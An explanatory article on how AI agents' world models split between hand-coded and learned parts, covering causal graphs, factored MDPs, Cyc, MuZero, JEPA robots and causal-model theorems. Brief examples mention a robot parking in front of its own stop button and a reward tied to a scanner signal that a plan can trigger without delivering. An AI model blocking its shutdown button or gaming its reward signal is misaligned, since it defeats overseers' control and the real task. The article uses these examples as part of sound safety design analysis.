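# Hand-coding or learning an AI agent's world model: what a programmer can specify, what must be learned, and what the split can guarantee

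## What is a world model, and which parts of it can be written by hand?

A world model is a description, inside an artificial agent or available to it, that predicts how the world will change after each action the agent might take. The agent can use it to test a course of action before carrying it out. The idea is older than the field of artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could compare alternatives and choose the best. Researchers still disagree about whether a world model should be innate, learned or a mixture of the two.

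For a machine, that disagreement becomes an engineering choice about which parts of the model a programmer writes by hand and which parts a learning system fits to data. That choice affects how much data the agent needs and what anyone can prove about its behaviour.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or how to build one, and people apply the name to both video generators and robot simulators. For an agent that plans, the useful definition is the narrow one in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), where a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also defines the term by function rather than architecture. It reserves the word "controllable" for models whose predictions respond correctly when the robot acts differently, and a program can generate convincing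 video without doing this.

### States, actions and plans

A warehouse robot, for example, carries parcels across a floor of 100 cells. Its *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the cell it occupies, its battery charge on a ten-level scale, whether it holds a parcel, and whether someone has pressed its stop button. That makes 100 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 possible states. The robot has seven *actions*. It can move one cell in any of four directions, load, unload or wait.

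The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Moving east usually puts the robot one cell further east with a little less charge, but sometimes a wheel slips and the robot stays where it was. A programmer could ignore the slips and write a deterministic function with a single outcome per action. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that deterministic models are often simpler but may blur uncertain futures.

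Two more ingredients define the robot's goal. The *reward function* assigns a number to events, such as 10 for each delivered parcel. The *discount factor*, written γ, is usually a little below 1. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, so later rewards count for less. The states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for problems of this kind.

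The agent then plans by searching through predicted futures. It applies the transition function to the present state and a candidate action, then applies it again to each result for as many steps as the plan needs. It adds up the discounted reward along each predicted run, averages over the chance events, and picks the plan with the highest expected total. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the battery is low. Going straight to the drop-off point takes 6 steps, and the model predicts an 80% chance that the battery will last, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 × 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 4.25. Recharging first makes delivery certain but takes 10 steps, so the expected reward is 10 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.49. The robot therefore goes straight there. If the true chance is only 60%, the direct route is worth just 3.19, and the robot has chosen the worse plan because the model's probability was wrong,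 even though it searched correctly.

### Arrows and functions

Written as a table, the robot's transition function has 4,000 × 7 × 4,000 entries, or 112 million. A *causal graph* splits up this table. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable has a *structural function*, which computes its value from the variables whose arrows point to it.

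Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a design study of safety mechanisms for hypothetical machines that match or exceed humans at general problem solving, introduces this notation with a game of dice. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. The graph has three variables (green, red and sum), with an arrow from each die to the sum. The structural function of each die gives every face a probability of 1/6, and the structural function of the sum is plain addition. These rules settle everything else, because the probability of a complete outcome is a product with one factor per variable:

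P(green = x, red = y, sum = s) = P(green = x) · P(red = y) · P(sum = s | green = x, red = y)

The last factor is 1 if s equals x + y and 0 otherwise, so a sum of 12 has probability 1/36. The graph also describes a simulator that picks random values for the two dice and then adds them.

Putting a six on every side of the red die replaces the structural function of one variable in the graph and leaves the other two functions alone. Such a replacement is an *intervention*. The new sum is green + 6, and Holtman gives the probability that it exceeds the old sum as 5/6. This figure assumes that the green die shows the same number in both worlds, so that number cancels out and the new sum is larger whenever the original red die showed anything but a six. If the green die is rolled again in the altered world, the probability drops to 20/27, about 0.74.

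Either way, each sum on its own has the same distribution, so records of games played separately in the two worlds can't show which comparison is right. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes the general point about counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in the same episode if one thing had been different. To answer one, a model has to infer the circumstances behind the actual episode, change one mechanism, and predict again with those circumstances held fixed. Several models can agree on all the observations, and sometimes on the effects of interventions too, and still give different answers. Choosing one answer therefore requires an assumption that fitting the data can't supply.

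Holtman also distinguishes between hand-written rules that are theories and those that are specifications. Suppose a player throws two ones and writes down 12. If the dice model is a theory of what happens at the table, the model is wrong, but if it is a specification of the game, the player has made a mistake. "A full battery lasts 200 moves" is a theory about the warehouse robot, while "The robot stands still once someone presses the stop button" is closer to a specification, which engineers must build the robot to satisfy.

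Each structural function can be written by a programmer or learned from data, independently of the others. A language model may now write the code instead of the programmer. If the red die is loaded and nobody knows how, the programmer can keep the rules for the green die and the addition, throw the red die 600 times, and replace the 1/6 probabilities with the observed frequencies. The rest of the model doesn't change, because each function only has to accept the right inputs and return the right kind of output. For the robot, the movement rule can come from a floor map and the battery rule from a neural network fitted to old trip logs. But the functions' errors are not independent once the agent starts planning. If it predicts twenty steps ahead, the battery rule's output is an input to the movement rule at every step, so an error in the learned rule carries into the output of the hand-written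 one.

### What a programmer can fix

The programmer's broadest choice is which variables to include. Once the programmer has named cell, battery, parcel and button, the learner still has to find out how they change. It cannot easily make up for a missing variable. If the floor is sometimes wet and the model has no variable for that, skidding looks random, and the learner averages over wet and dry days however many logs it trains on. Variables can also be very coarse. Holtman's agent designs represent the agent's whole environment at one moment as a single node, and a small function computes from it whether the stop button is down.

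The programmer can next specify the arrows, which show what each variable depends on. Theory shows how much the correct arrows can reduce what must be learned. The robot's next battery level plausibly depends on its present level, the action and whether it carries a parcel. That gives 10 × 7 × 2 = 140 situations to learn about, compared with 28,000 in the unstructured table. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) studies the general case, in which the transition function splits into one factor per variable and each factor depends on only a few others. Its example is a production line on which each machine responds only to its direct neighbours. With ten machines of five states each, the line has 5<sup>10</sup> states, nearly ten million, but a machine and its two neighbours together have only 125.

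Osband and Van Roy measure the saving in regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Any algorithm that must handle every possible Markov decision process will, on some of them, have regret of at least order √(SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and T is the elapsed time. Given the graph, regret instead grows with the number of parameters in the factors, which can be exponentially smaller. The graph reduces the data needed but not necessarily the computing time, since finding the best plan can still take exponentially long. Both of their algorithms need the graph in advance, and their bounds assume that it is correct. *Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs* (2020) studies the same intermediate setting, with a known structure and unknown reward and transition probabilities.

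An unnecessary arrow mostly means that the learner needs more data, because it can learn that the arrow has no effect. A missing arrow is worse, because more data cannot correct the resulting error. Suppose the robot sometimes parks in front of its own stop button, where it keeps people from reaching the button. If the graph has no arrow from the robot's cell to the button, the model predicts the same chance of a press wherever the robot stands.

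The programmer can go further and write whole functions. Amazon Robotics did this for real fleets in *DeepFleet* (2025). The floor is a graph of locations and permitted moves, and a robot's state is its position, heading, goal and load. In one version, a neural network with 97 million parameters predicts each robot's next action, and a short deterministic program works out the consequences. A robot reserves the locations it needs for its move and waits if another robot already holds one of them. In 60-second traffic forecasts on days and floors kept out of training, this version was off by 8.68 metres on average. A version with 900 million parameters that predicts the next image of the entire floor was off by 25.02 metres, and its robots made large jumps from one second to the next.

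The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also differ in training data and in how much of the floor they take into account. Still, the reservation program moves a robot only through locations it has reserved, so it cannot predict such jumps. However, it would predict that a robot with a jammed wheel keeps moving, because it includes only one reason for a move to fail.

Sometimes the programmer knows the form of a function but not its numbers. Battery drain per move, for example, might be a fixed amount plus a further amount for each kilogram the parcel weighs. The programmer can estimate both numbers from data or copy them from the manufacturer's sheet. Copying them leaves nothing to learn, but they become wrong as the battery ages, and the robot then sets out on trips it cannot finish, as in the example where the 80% was really 60%.

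A constraint rules out some predictions but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is true. In the warehouse, one constraint is that parcels do not vanish. The learner still has to work out where each parcel goes, and the rule fails if someone takes a parcel home. In physics, the usual constraints are conservation laws. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) describes a network that learns a quantity analogous to total energy and predicts only motions that keep it constant. But friction, contact and motors all change a system's energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that such networks fit damped systems poorly unless they get an extra term for outside forces.

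Their results on frictionless systems are more surprising. The network conserved the energy it had learned, but this could differ from the true energy, and the error in the true energy grew over time just as it did in a network without the constraint. Most of the advantage came from a simpler piece of hand-written physics, the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position.

The programmer also defines the interface between the agent and its surroundings. In DeepFleet, the listed actions are driving forward some number of locations, turning, loading or unloading, and waiting. An agent cannot plan an action that is not on its list. A robot rarely observes its state directly, so the learner has to infer it from sensor readings. If the programmer equates the count of wheel turns with distance travelled, every wheel slip makes the model place the robot in the wrong cell. Holtman includes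 the physical sensors and actuators in the environment state, which at least lets the model represent a broken camera.

Finally, the programmer chooses what to reward, which might be the parcel lying in the right chute or the scanner signal that reports a parcel there. The learner works out which actions bring about the rewarded event. The two choices look alike until some plan sets off the scanner without a parcel. If the reward is attached to the signal, that plan scores as well as a real delivery and may take fewer steps. Holtman expects any goal that people specify for a very capable agent to be somewhat inaccurate, whether they code it by hand or have a machine learn it from examples.

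### Constraints and priors

The harm from a false choice depends on how firmly the programmer has fixed it. A *hard constraint* removes the alternatives from the model, and no amount of data can restore them. A *prior* initially makes the programmer's choice more probable than the alternatives, but data can overturn it.

Suppose a programmer puts the odds at 99 to 1 that carrying a parcel has no effect on battery drain, and each loaded trip then produces a reading that is twice as probable if the parcel does have an effect. By Bayes' rule, each trip doubles the odds of an effect, so after seven trips they are 128 to 99 in favor. If the programmer instead leaves out the arrow from parcel to battery, the model gives an effect zero probability, and no number of trips can raise it.

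In neural networks, a penalty added to the training error acts much like a prior. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a physical law expressed as such a penalty as "encouraged rather than guaranteed", and warns that a hard constraint that encodes the wrong law biases the model in ways a penalty would not.

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, built a network that falls between strictly symmetric networks and those with no built-in symmetry. Each layer is the sum of a part that obeys an assumed symmetry and a free part that does not. A prior favours the symmetric part, so the free part learns only what the symmetry doesn't explain. They tested the network on simulated mechanical systems, including a double pendulum whose rotational symmetry they broke by adding wind. It did as well as a strictly symmetric network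 when the symmetry was exact, and as well as a network with no built-in symmetry when they had assumed the wrong symmetry. It did better than both when the symmetry was only approximate.

If only accuracy matters, that is a good reason to use priors, but a safety argument may need a hard constraint. For example, the argument might be that the robot's score cannot depend on the stop button because no path of arrows leads from the button to the reward. If only a prior discourages that path, new data can put it back, and the argument no longer holds. A hard constraint keeps the path out of the model permanently, even if the button does affect the reward in the real warehouse.

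## What happened when programmers wrote the whole model, or almost none of it?

Early AI programs used world models that people had written in full. One of them was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in the late 1960s. It answered questions in ordinary English about blocks and pyramids on a tabletop, such as Quanta Magazine's example, "Can a pyramid support a block?" The program stored each object's shape and position as facts, and it had procedures that updated those facts whenever a simulated arm moved something. The tabletop existed only inside the computer, so the model described it exactly and was, in Holtman's terms, a specification rather than a theory.

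On a real table, blocks slip, stick together and fall off the edge, and the programmer has to anticipate each of these. Handcrafted models like SHRDLU's never scaled to realistic settings.

### Forty years of Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written programs that made promising mathematical discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. He concluded that AI needed a vast stock of common sense, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Lenat expected that once the stock was large enough, Cyc would begin to learn by itself, by reading text and running scientific experiments.

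Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his staff typed in, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such facts out because readers already know them.

To find these facts, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's background knowledge. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a sentence about a horse that somebody leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". The reader can tell that "its" refers to the horse because barns don't have heads. A staff member would generalise this to "animals have heads", write it in a formal logical language, check it by hand and file it under the contexts in which it holds.

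A reasoning program then combined the entries. Suppose a woman sees her daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the woman is smiling. The program assumes that she is not. It then combines statements two at a time, using this assumption and rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", until it reaches a contradiction. The assumption must therefore be false, so she is smiling. The list of steps is also an explanation that a person can check, which is an advantage over a neural network.

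In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules. The IT History Society gives his estimate of the labour as 350 person-years, though other accounts say at least 1,000. Cyc held about a million assertions by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017. Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. That is 120 times as many rules as Lenat estimated, at a little under seven dollars each. Cycorp, the company that ran the project, found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

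Each rule cost little, and Lenat's team found ways to save work. For example, a single rule about the biological family tree (two groups of living things share no members unless one group contains the other) replaced about a hundred million separate statements such as "a moose is not a mouse". But the learning Lenat had predicted never started.

One problem was that almost every rule in Cyc had exceptions, so the rules were true only by default. Lenat and Marcus admit that a long chain of usually-true steps can end in an error. If each step holds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, an argument of a hundred steps holds only 37% of the time. A general-purpose reasoning program was also far too slow for so rich a logical language, so the team wrote faster programs for particular types of question, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

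For an agent, the most important gap in Cyc was the type of knowledge it held. Lenat and Marcus concede that even a natural language may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and a robot needs a great deal of this kind of knowledge. One example of Cyc's knowledge in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) is that an apple falls to the ground if you let go of it. A planner would also need to predict where the apple will land, how long it will take to fall and how likely it is to roll under a shelf.

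Outsiders had little chance to find out how good Cyc was. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's lukewarm reception may have been because it was a closed system. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. The record is therefore good evidence that hand-entered knowledge did not lead to large-scale learning, but weaker evidence about how much the finished rules could do.

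### Robots without a model

By the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had given up on world models and was arguing that "the world is its own best model". *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots made of many parts that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action. The parts share no central description of the world. If somebody closes a door, the robot senses the closed door and has no stored map to correct. These robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices, which SHRDLU could not have done.

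Brooks allowed some kinds of internal description. A later history, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him and his statement that a robot may contain "partial models of the world".

A robot with no model cannot compare the future results of its actions. The warehouse robot can sense its current battery charge, but it cannot predict whether that charge will last until the drop-off point. An engineer could give it a fixed rule, such as "recharge below level three", but then the engineer has done the planning, using their own mental model.

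### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument against building in human knowledge. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward. He argues that hand-written knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then plateaus. The knowledge also complicates the program in ways that make it harder to benefit from more computation. Researchers add it because their projects are short, so they plan as if their computing budget were fixed. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, and eventually somebody with a simpler method and a much larger computer overtakes them.

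For example, if the price of computation halved every two years, waiting less than seven years would cut the cost of running a program by as much as a hand-written rule that made it ten times more efficient.

Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. From such cases he also concludes that, because the world is endlessly complex, programmers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover things like space, objects, other agents and symmetries, rather than their own ideas of them.

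The evidence for that further conclusion is weaker than for the rest. Speech recognition and vision are about perception, and none of the systems he mentions there had to predict the results of its own actions. He credits the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov to massive search, but Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, say that the winning program, Deep Blue, had an architecture very similar to that of later chess engines, which judge positions by features that grandmasters handcrafted. Every chess program in the story also had the rules of the game written into it. Search and learning had replaced human judgement about which positions are good, but not yet the transition function.

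Some rules save only a constant factor, while a structure such as a correct graph can save an exponential one in Osband and Van Roy's analysis. Cheaper computers do not easily make up for the lack of an exponential saving, although a learner might find the graph for itself.

Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human work had only moved. The networks that label images so well are convolutional, meaning that people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also collect and label the training images, and Brooks counts the labels as built-in knowledge too. When designers leave knowledge out, a network can make mistakes that people wouldn't. Brooks describes one for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which people don't do because they know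 that stop signs are red.

He also wanted every resource counted, including power and money. In 2019 a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

The two men are partly counting different things. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and some invariances. The same convolutional design works for images of cats, X-rays and road signs, while a rule about king safety is useful only in chess. In the fields Sutton names, people now hand-write less knowledge of particular subjects, but they do no less design work.

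Holtman replied that the preference for learning everything is a fashion in theoretical machine learning, and that hand-coding parts of the world model never went out of fashion among people who build industrial robots or try to make self-driving cars safe. He added that some early AI researchers built robots with fully hand-coded models and were proud of them. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects very capable machines to learn their models from scratch, asked whether those researchers had written into the code which doors were open. Holtman answered that the robots had a few sensors, and that the programmers hand-coded both the steps that turned sensor signals into details of the model and anything the sensors could not detect.

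Holtman gives no figures for how common the practice is. Amazon's DeepFleet is a recent example, since its more accurate version kept a hand-written program for reserving floor space. Writing this part by hand makes sense because Amazon made the reservation rules and knows them exactly, while a robot learning them by trial and error would have collisions along the way.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero come closest to a controlled comparison because they used almost the same search method. Programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of the game, while MuZero learned a substitute for them.

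AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, it searches a tree of continuations, mostly exploring moves that the network rates highly. It starts by playing at random against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimate comes closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to those produced by the search.

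Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero no knowledge of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) beyond the rules. It surpassed Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised chips generated games. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi champion program Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws, and its own predecessor at Go by 60 games to 40. Stockfish and Elmo ran on different hardware from AlphaZero, so the margins against them are only a rough guide. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the result was less general than the phrase "one algorithm" suggests. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

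Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list three places where AlphaZero's search used the rules. They supplied the next position after each move, the legal moves at every point in the tree, and the points at which a game ended. MuZero replaces all three with learned functions:

- s<sub>0</sub> = h(recent observations) turns what the program sees into an internal state.
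- (r<sub>k</sub>, s<sub>k</sub>) = g(s<sub>k−1</sub>, a<sub>k</sub>) takes an internal state and an imagined action, and returns the reward and the next internal state.
- (p<sub>k</sub>, v<sub>k</sub>) = f(s<sub>k</sub>) gives the move probabilities and the expected future reward.

The middle function, g, is the learned counterpart of a transition function. To train, the system takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds in the next five actions the player took, and compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened and what the search recommended. It then adjusts all three functions together.

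This procedure doesn't require the internal state to resemble a chessboard. MuZero can represent two positions identically if they lead to the same rewards and the same best moves. That makes learning easier, but it means the model has no variable that a programmer could identify as the white queen.

Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Its model also worked well in searches much longer than those it had trained with. Given ten seconds a move instead of a tenth of a second, MuZero still played Go as well as a search that used the true rules.

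The larger gain was in the range of games MuZero could learn, which also included 57 Atari video games played from the screen image. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which had no model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 imagined continuations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

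They describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules. That is true of its search, but DeepMind still supplied a great deal:

- A conventional game program enforced the rules during training, announced the results and told MuZero which moves were legal in the actual position. MuZero had to do without that list only for imagined later positions.
- The designers fixed the inputs. The network saw the last eight positions in Go and shogi but the last 100 in chess, so that it could predict draws correctly. Only someone who knows the drawing rules of chess would choose that number.
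- In Atari they fixed the list of 18 actions, and in evaluation MuZero repeated each chosen action for four frames.
- They fixed what counted as reward (the game score, or a win, draw or loss), the discount factor, the search method and the architecture of the networks. They also made g deterministic, and left games of chance to future work.

MuZero also gave up a guarantee. AlphaZero's search can never pass through an illegal position, because its hand-written rules do not generate one. MuZero's search can pass through illegal positions and continue past the end of the game. In practice, the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. This learned tendency is good enough for winning at chess, but a safety argument would need the hard constraint that AlphaZero had.

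### What designers still fix

Many recent learned models for robots belong to a family called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the list for the next image, given an action. Planning is fast because the predictor doesn't generate the image itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) works this way, and its encoder is frozen, meaning that training on robot data cannot change it. Otherwise the encoder could collapse, giving every image nearly the same numbers, which would be easy to predict but useless.

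*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a weakness of such models. Each robot has its own action format, so the pair [2, 4] might mean a distance for one robot and part of a force for another. LaLa-World rewrites every action as a sentence, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and uses a small language model as the predictor. It can then learn from many robots at once, and from captioned videos with no robot in them. It averaged 72.1% success on five simulated tasks, against 64.6% for the best earlier model, which needed separate training for each domain. It did worse than that model in a maze task and on recordings from real robot arms. In simulated kitchens it had never trained on, it succeeded in 47% of attempts to place an object.

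*Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (Chahe and Zhou, 2026) describes a navigation system called PiJEPA. One network takes an instruction such as "move towards the stairs" and proposes movements, which a learned world model then tests and refines. The first network gives displacements relative to a fixed map direction, but the world model needs them relative to the direction the robot is facing, so Chahe and Zhou convert them with a hand-written rotation. The rotation is basic trigonometry, so there was no reason to learn it.

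| System | Actions | Time step | Architecture | Reward or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (Atari) | 18 game commands | One decision every four frames | Same design for all 57 games, deterministic | Game score, discounted by 0.997 per step |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | List of numbers specific to the robot | Next recorded frame | Frozen video encoder, learned predictor | Distance from a goal image |
| PiJEPA | Four numbers for displacement and turn | Next recorded frame | Frozen encoder, learned predictor | Distance from a goal image |
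| LaLa-World | Sentences from fixed templates | Next recorded frame | Frozen encoder, language model as predictor | Distance from a goal image |

In the three robot systems, the designers wrote no rules about how objects move, but they still chose what the robot can do, the length of each time step and what counts as success.

Yann LeCun, the deep-learning researcher who proposed JEPA, would divide the work in roughly this way on principle. Quanta Magazine contrasts him with Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are betting that a world model will form inside a neural network if the training data are rich enough. LeCun thinks a new architecture has to provide the scaffolding. In the design he published in 2022, the agent learns its world model from observation, but its basic costs are hard-wired, and training cannot change them. A separate learned part, the critic, estimates the agent's future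 values of those costs.

A hard-wired cost is attractive for safety because training cannot change it. But its input may still have to be learned. A hard-wired penalty for a low battery can read the battery gauge, while a penalty for hurting people has to take its input from the learned part, so its effect depends on what that part has learned to recognize as a person.

PiJEPA shows a mild form of the problem. It scores plans with a formula that Chahe and Zhou wrote by hand, the average squared difference between the predicted and the desired list of numbers. When they ran the planner without the first network's proposals, it gave the most accurate headings with one encoder and the least accurate positions with the other. They suspect that the formula rewards facing the right way even when the robot is in the wrong place. Nobody chose that preference, which came from how the frozen encoder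 describes images.

The hand-written part of the model shrank most where data were plentiful and mistakes did little harm. MuZero used 20 billion frames of Atari, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second, and the worst outcome was a lost game. A warehouse cannot let its robots train for ten years while they collide with shelves. Song and colleagues got around the shortage of robot data by using video that took no robot time to collect and an encoder that others had already trained. We cannot tell from this history which condition matters more, because games meet both.

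## Do learning systems find the causal structure without being told?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself during training. If it does, and it has the right causal structure, a programmer has little reason to draw a causal graph. Two theorems from Google DeepMind give conditions under which an agent must have learned how its environment works. But researchers have trained networks that predicted taxi routes and planetary orbits very accurately without learning the street map or the law of gravity.

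### Two graphs for the same logs

Suppose a warehouse records, for each of 1,000 hours, whether the aisles were congested and whether the robots were slow. Both were true in 480 hours, only congestion in 120, only slowness in 120, and neither in 280.

Perhaps congestion slows the robots down. A graph with an arrow from congestion to slowness fits the log perfectly if the aisles are congested 60% of the time and the robots are slow in 80% of congested hours and 30% of clear ones. Or perhaps slow robots cause the congestion. A graph with the arrow reversed fits just as well, because any joint probability can be split in either order:

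P(congested) · P(slow | congested) = P(slow) · P(congested | slow)

A longer log would not help, since both graphs predict the same four proportions. Their predictions differ only if somebody intervenes, for example by changing the speed limit.

| | Congestion slows robots | Slow robots cause congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with congestion in the log | 60% | 60% |
| Slow hours with congestion in the log | 80% | 80% |
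| Congestion if every robot must drive slowly | 60% | 80% |
| Congestion if every robot must drive at normal speed | 60% | 30% |

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) relates this problem to the causal hierarchy theorem, a 2022 result that observations alone almost never suffice to answer every question about interventions. Additional assumptions sometimes settle the direction of an arrow, and records from a week with a lower speed limit would too. An agent that acts can collect such records itself by slowing down and observing what happens, while a network limited to old logs cannot.

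### What an agent must know to cope with changes

*Regret* is the difference between the best achievable expected score and the agent's own:

δ = E[score of the best policy] − E[score of the agent's policy]

If each correct forecast earns one point, and the best forecaster is right 80% of the time and the agent 75%, the agent's regret is 0.05 per forecast. Osband and Van Roy add up this shortfall over the whole learning period, while Richens and Everitt measure it on a single decision after training.

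They ask what an agent must know if its regret stays low when its environment changes. In their setting, an unknown causal graph connects the environment's variables. The agent observes some of them, makes one decision and receives a score. A change sets a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing the robots' speed, adding a constant to it or swapping slow and fast. A mixture applies one change with probability q and another otherwise. The agent knows which change or mixture applies, but gets no further training.

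The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every such change and mixture, for all the variables in the environment.
- Its decision affects the score but not the other variables that the score depends on. A forecast meets this condition, while driving a robot usually does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but don't prove it.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. If one decision were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
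- The variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.

If the agent's regret is zero, someone who knows the scoring rule can use the agent's decisions to work out the graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak arrows. The theorem excludes some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely the score varies but not its average. An environment drawn at random has zero probability of being one of these.

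The warehouse example shows how the proof works. Suppose that slow robots cause congestion and that the agent forecasts whether the aisles will be congested. The manager announces that every robot will drive slowly. The chance of congestion is now 80%, so an agent with zero regret forecasts congestion.

Next the manager announces a lottery. The robots will drive slowly, as before, but with probability 1 − q someone will also clear the aisles, so the chance of congestion is 0.8q. The agent forecasts congestion when q is above 0.625, where 0.8q = 0.5, and clear aisles when q is below it. An observer can find this switching point by trying many values of q, then divide 0.5 by it to recover the 80%. If congestion had been the cause of slow driving rather than its effect, the agent would have switched at about 0.83, which gives 60%.

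The observer then repeats the exercise with the robots at normal speed. If the two recovered probabilities differ, a path of arrows must lead from speed to congestion. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works backwards through the graph, recovering each variable's probabilities.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any scoring rule on the same variables. So an agent can cope with all these changes if and only if it has an accurate causal model.

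This doesn't mean that training will produce such an agent, and in the warehouse it implies that training on the 1,000-hour log alone can't. If a method could turn the log into an agent with low regret under every change, we could work out the direction of the arrow from the agent's forecasts. The log doesn't contain that information, so the method would have to add an assumption of its own. A programmer who knows the arrow's direction can supply it.

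### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do affect the environment, and consider a range of goals rather than a range of changes to the environment. The environment is a Markov decision process without the reward and discount factor. It has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent sees the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other.

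A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. An example of a sequence is to reach cell 12, then drive east and be in cell 13 one step later. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Regret is now measured relative to an optimal agent. An agent with a failure rate of δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, so with δ = 0.2 it succeeds at least 80% as often as an optimal agent.

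The theorem is that such an agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An examiner obtains the estimate by making the agent bet on the results of its own actions. Suppose driving east from cell 12 brings the robot to cell 13 in 90% of attempts, and the examiner wants to find this percentage. The examiner sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can wait first, then drive east from cell 12 a hundred times and arrive in cell 13 at most r times. Or it can move north first, then make the same hundred attempts and arrive more than r times.

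The agent cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so its only choice is the first action. When r is 50, an optimal agent moves north first, because more than 50 successes are almost certain. As the examiner raises r, the agent switches to waiting when r reaches 90, the median number of successes, so the estimate is 90 out of 100. The examiner repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state, which for the warehouse robot means 112 million entries.

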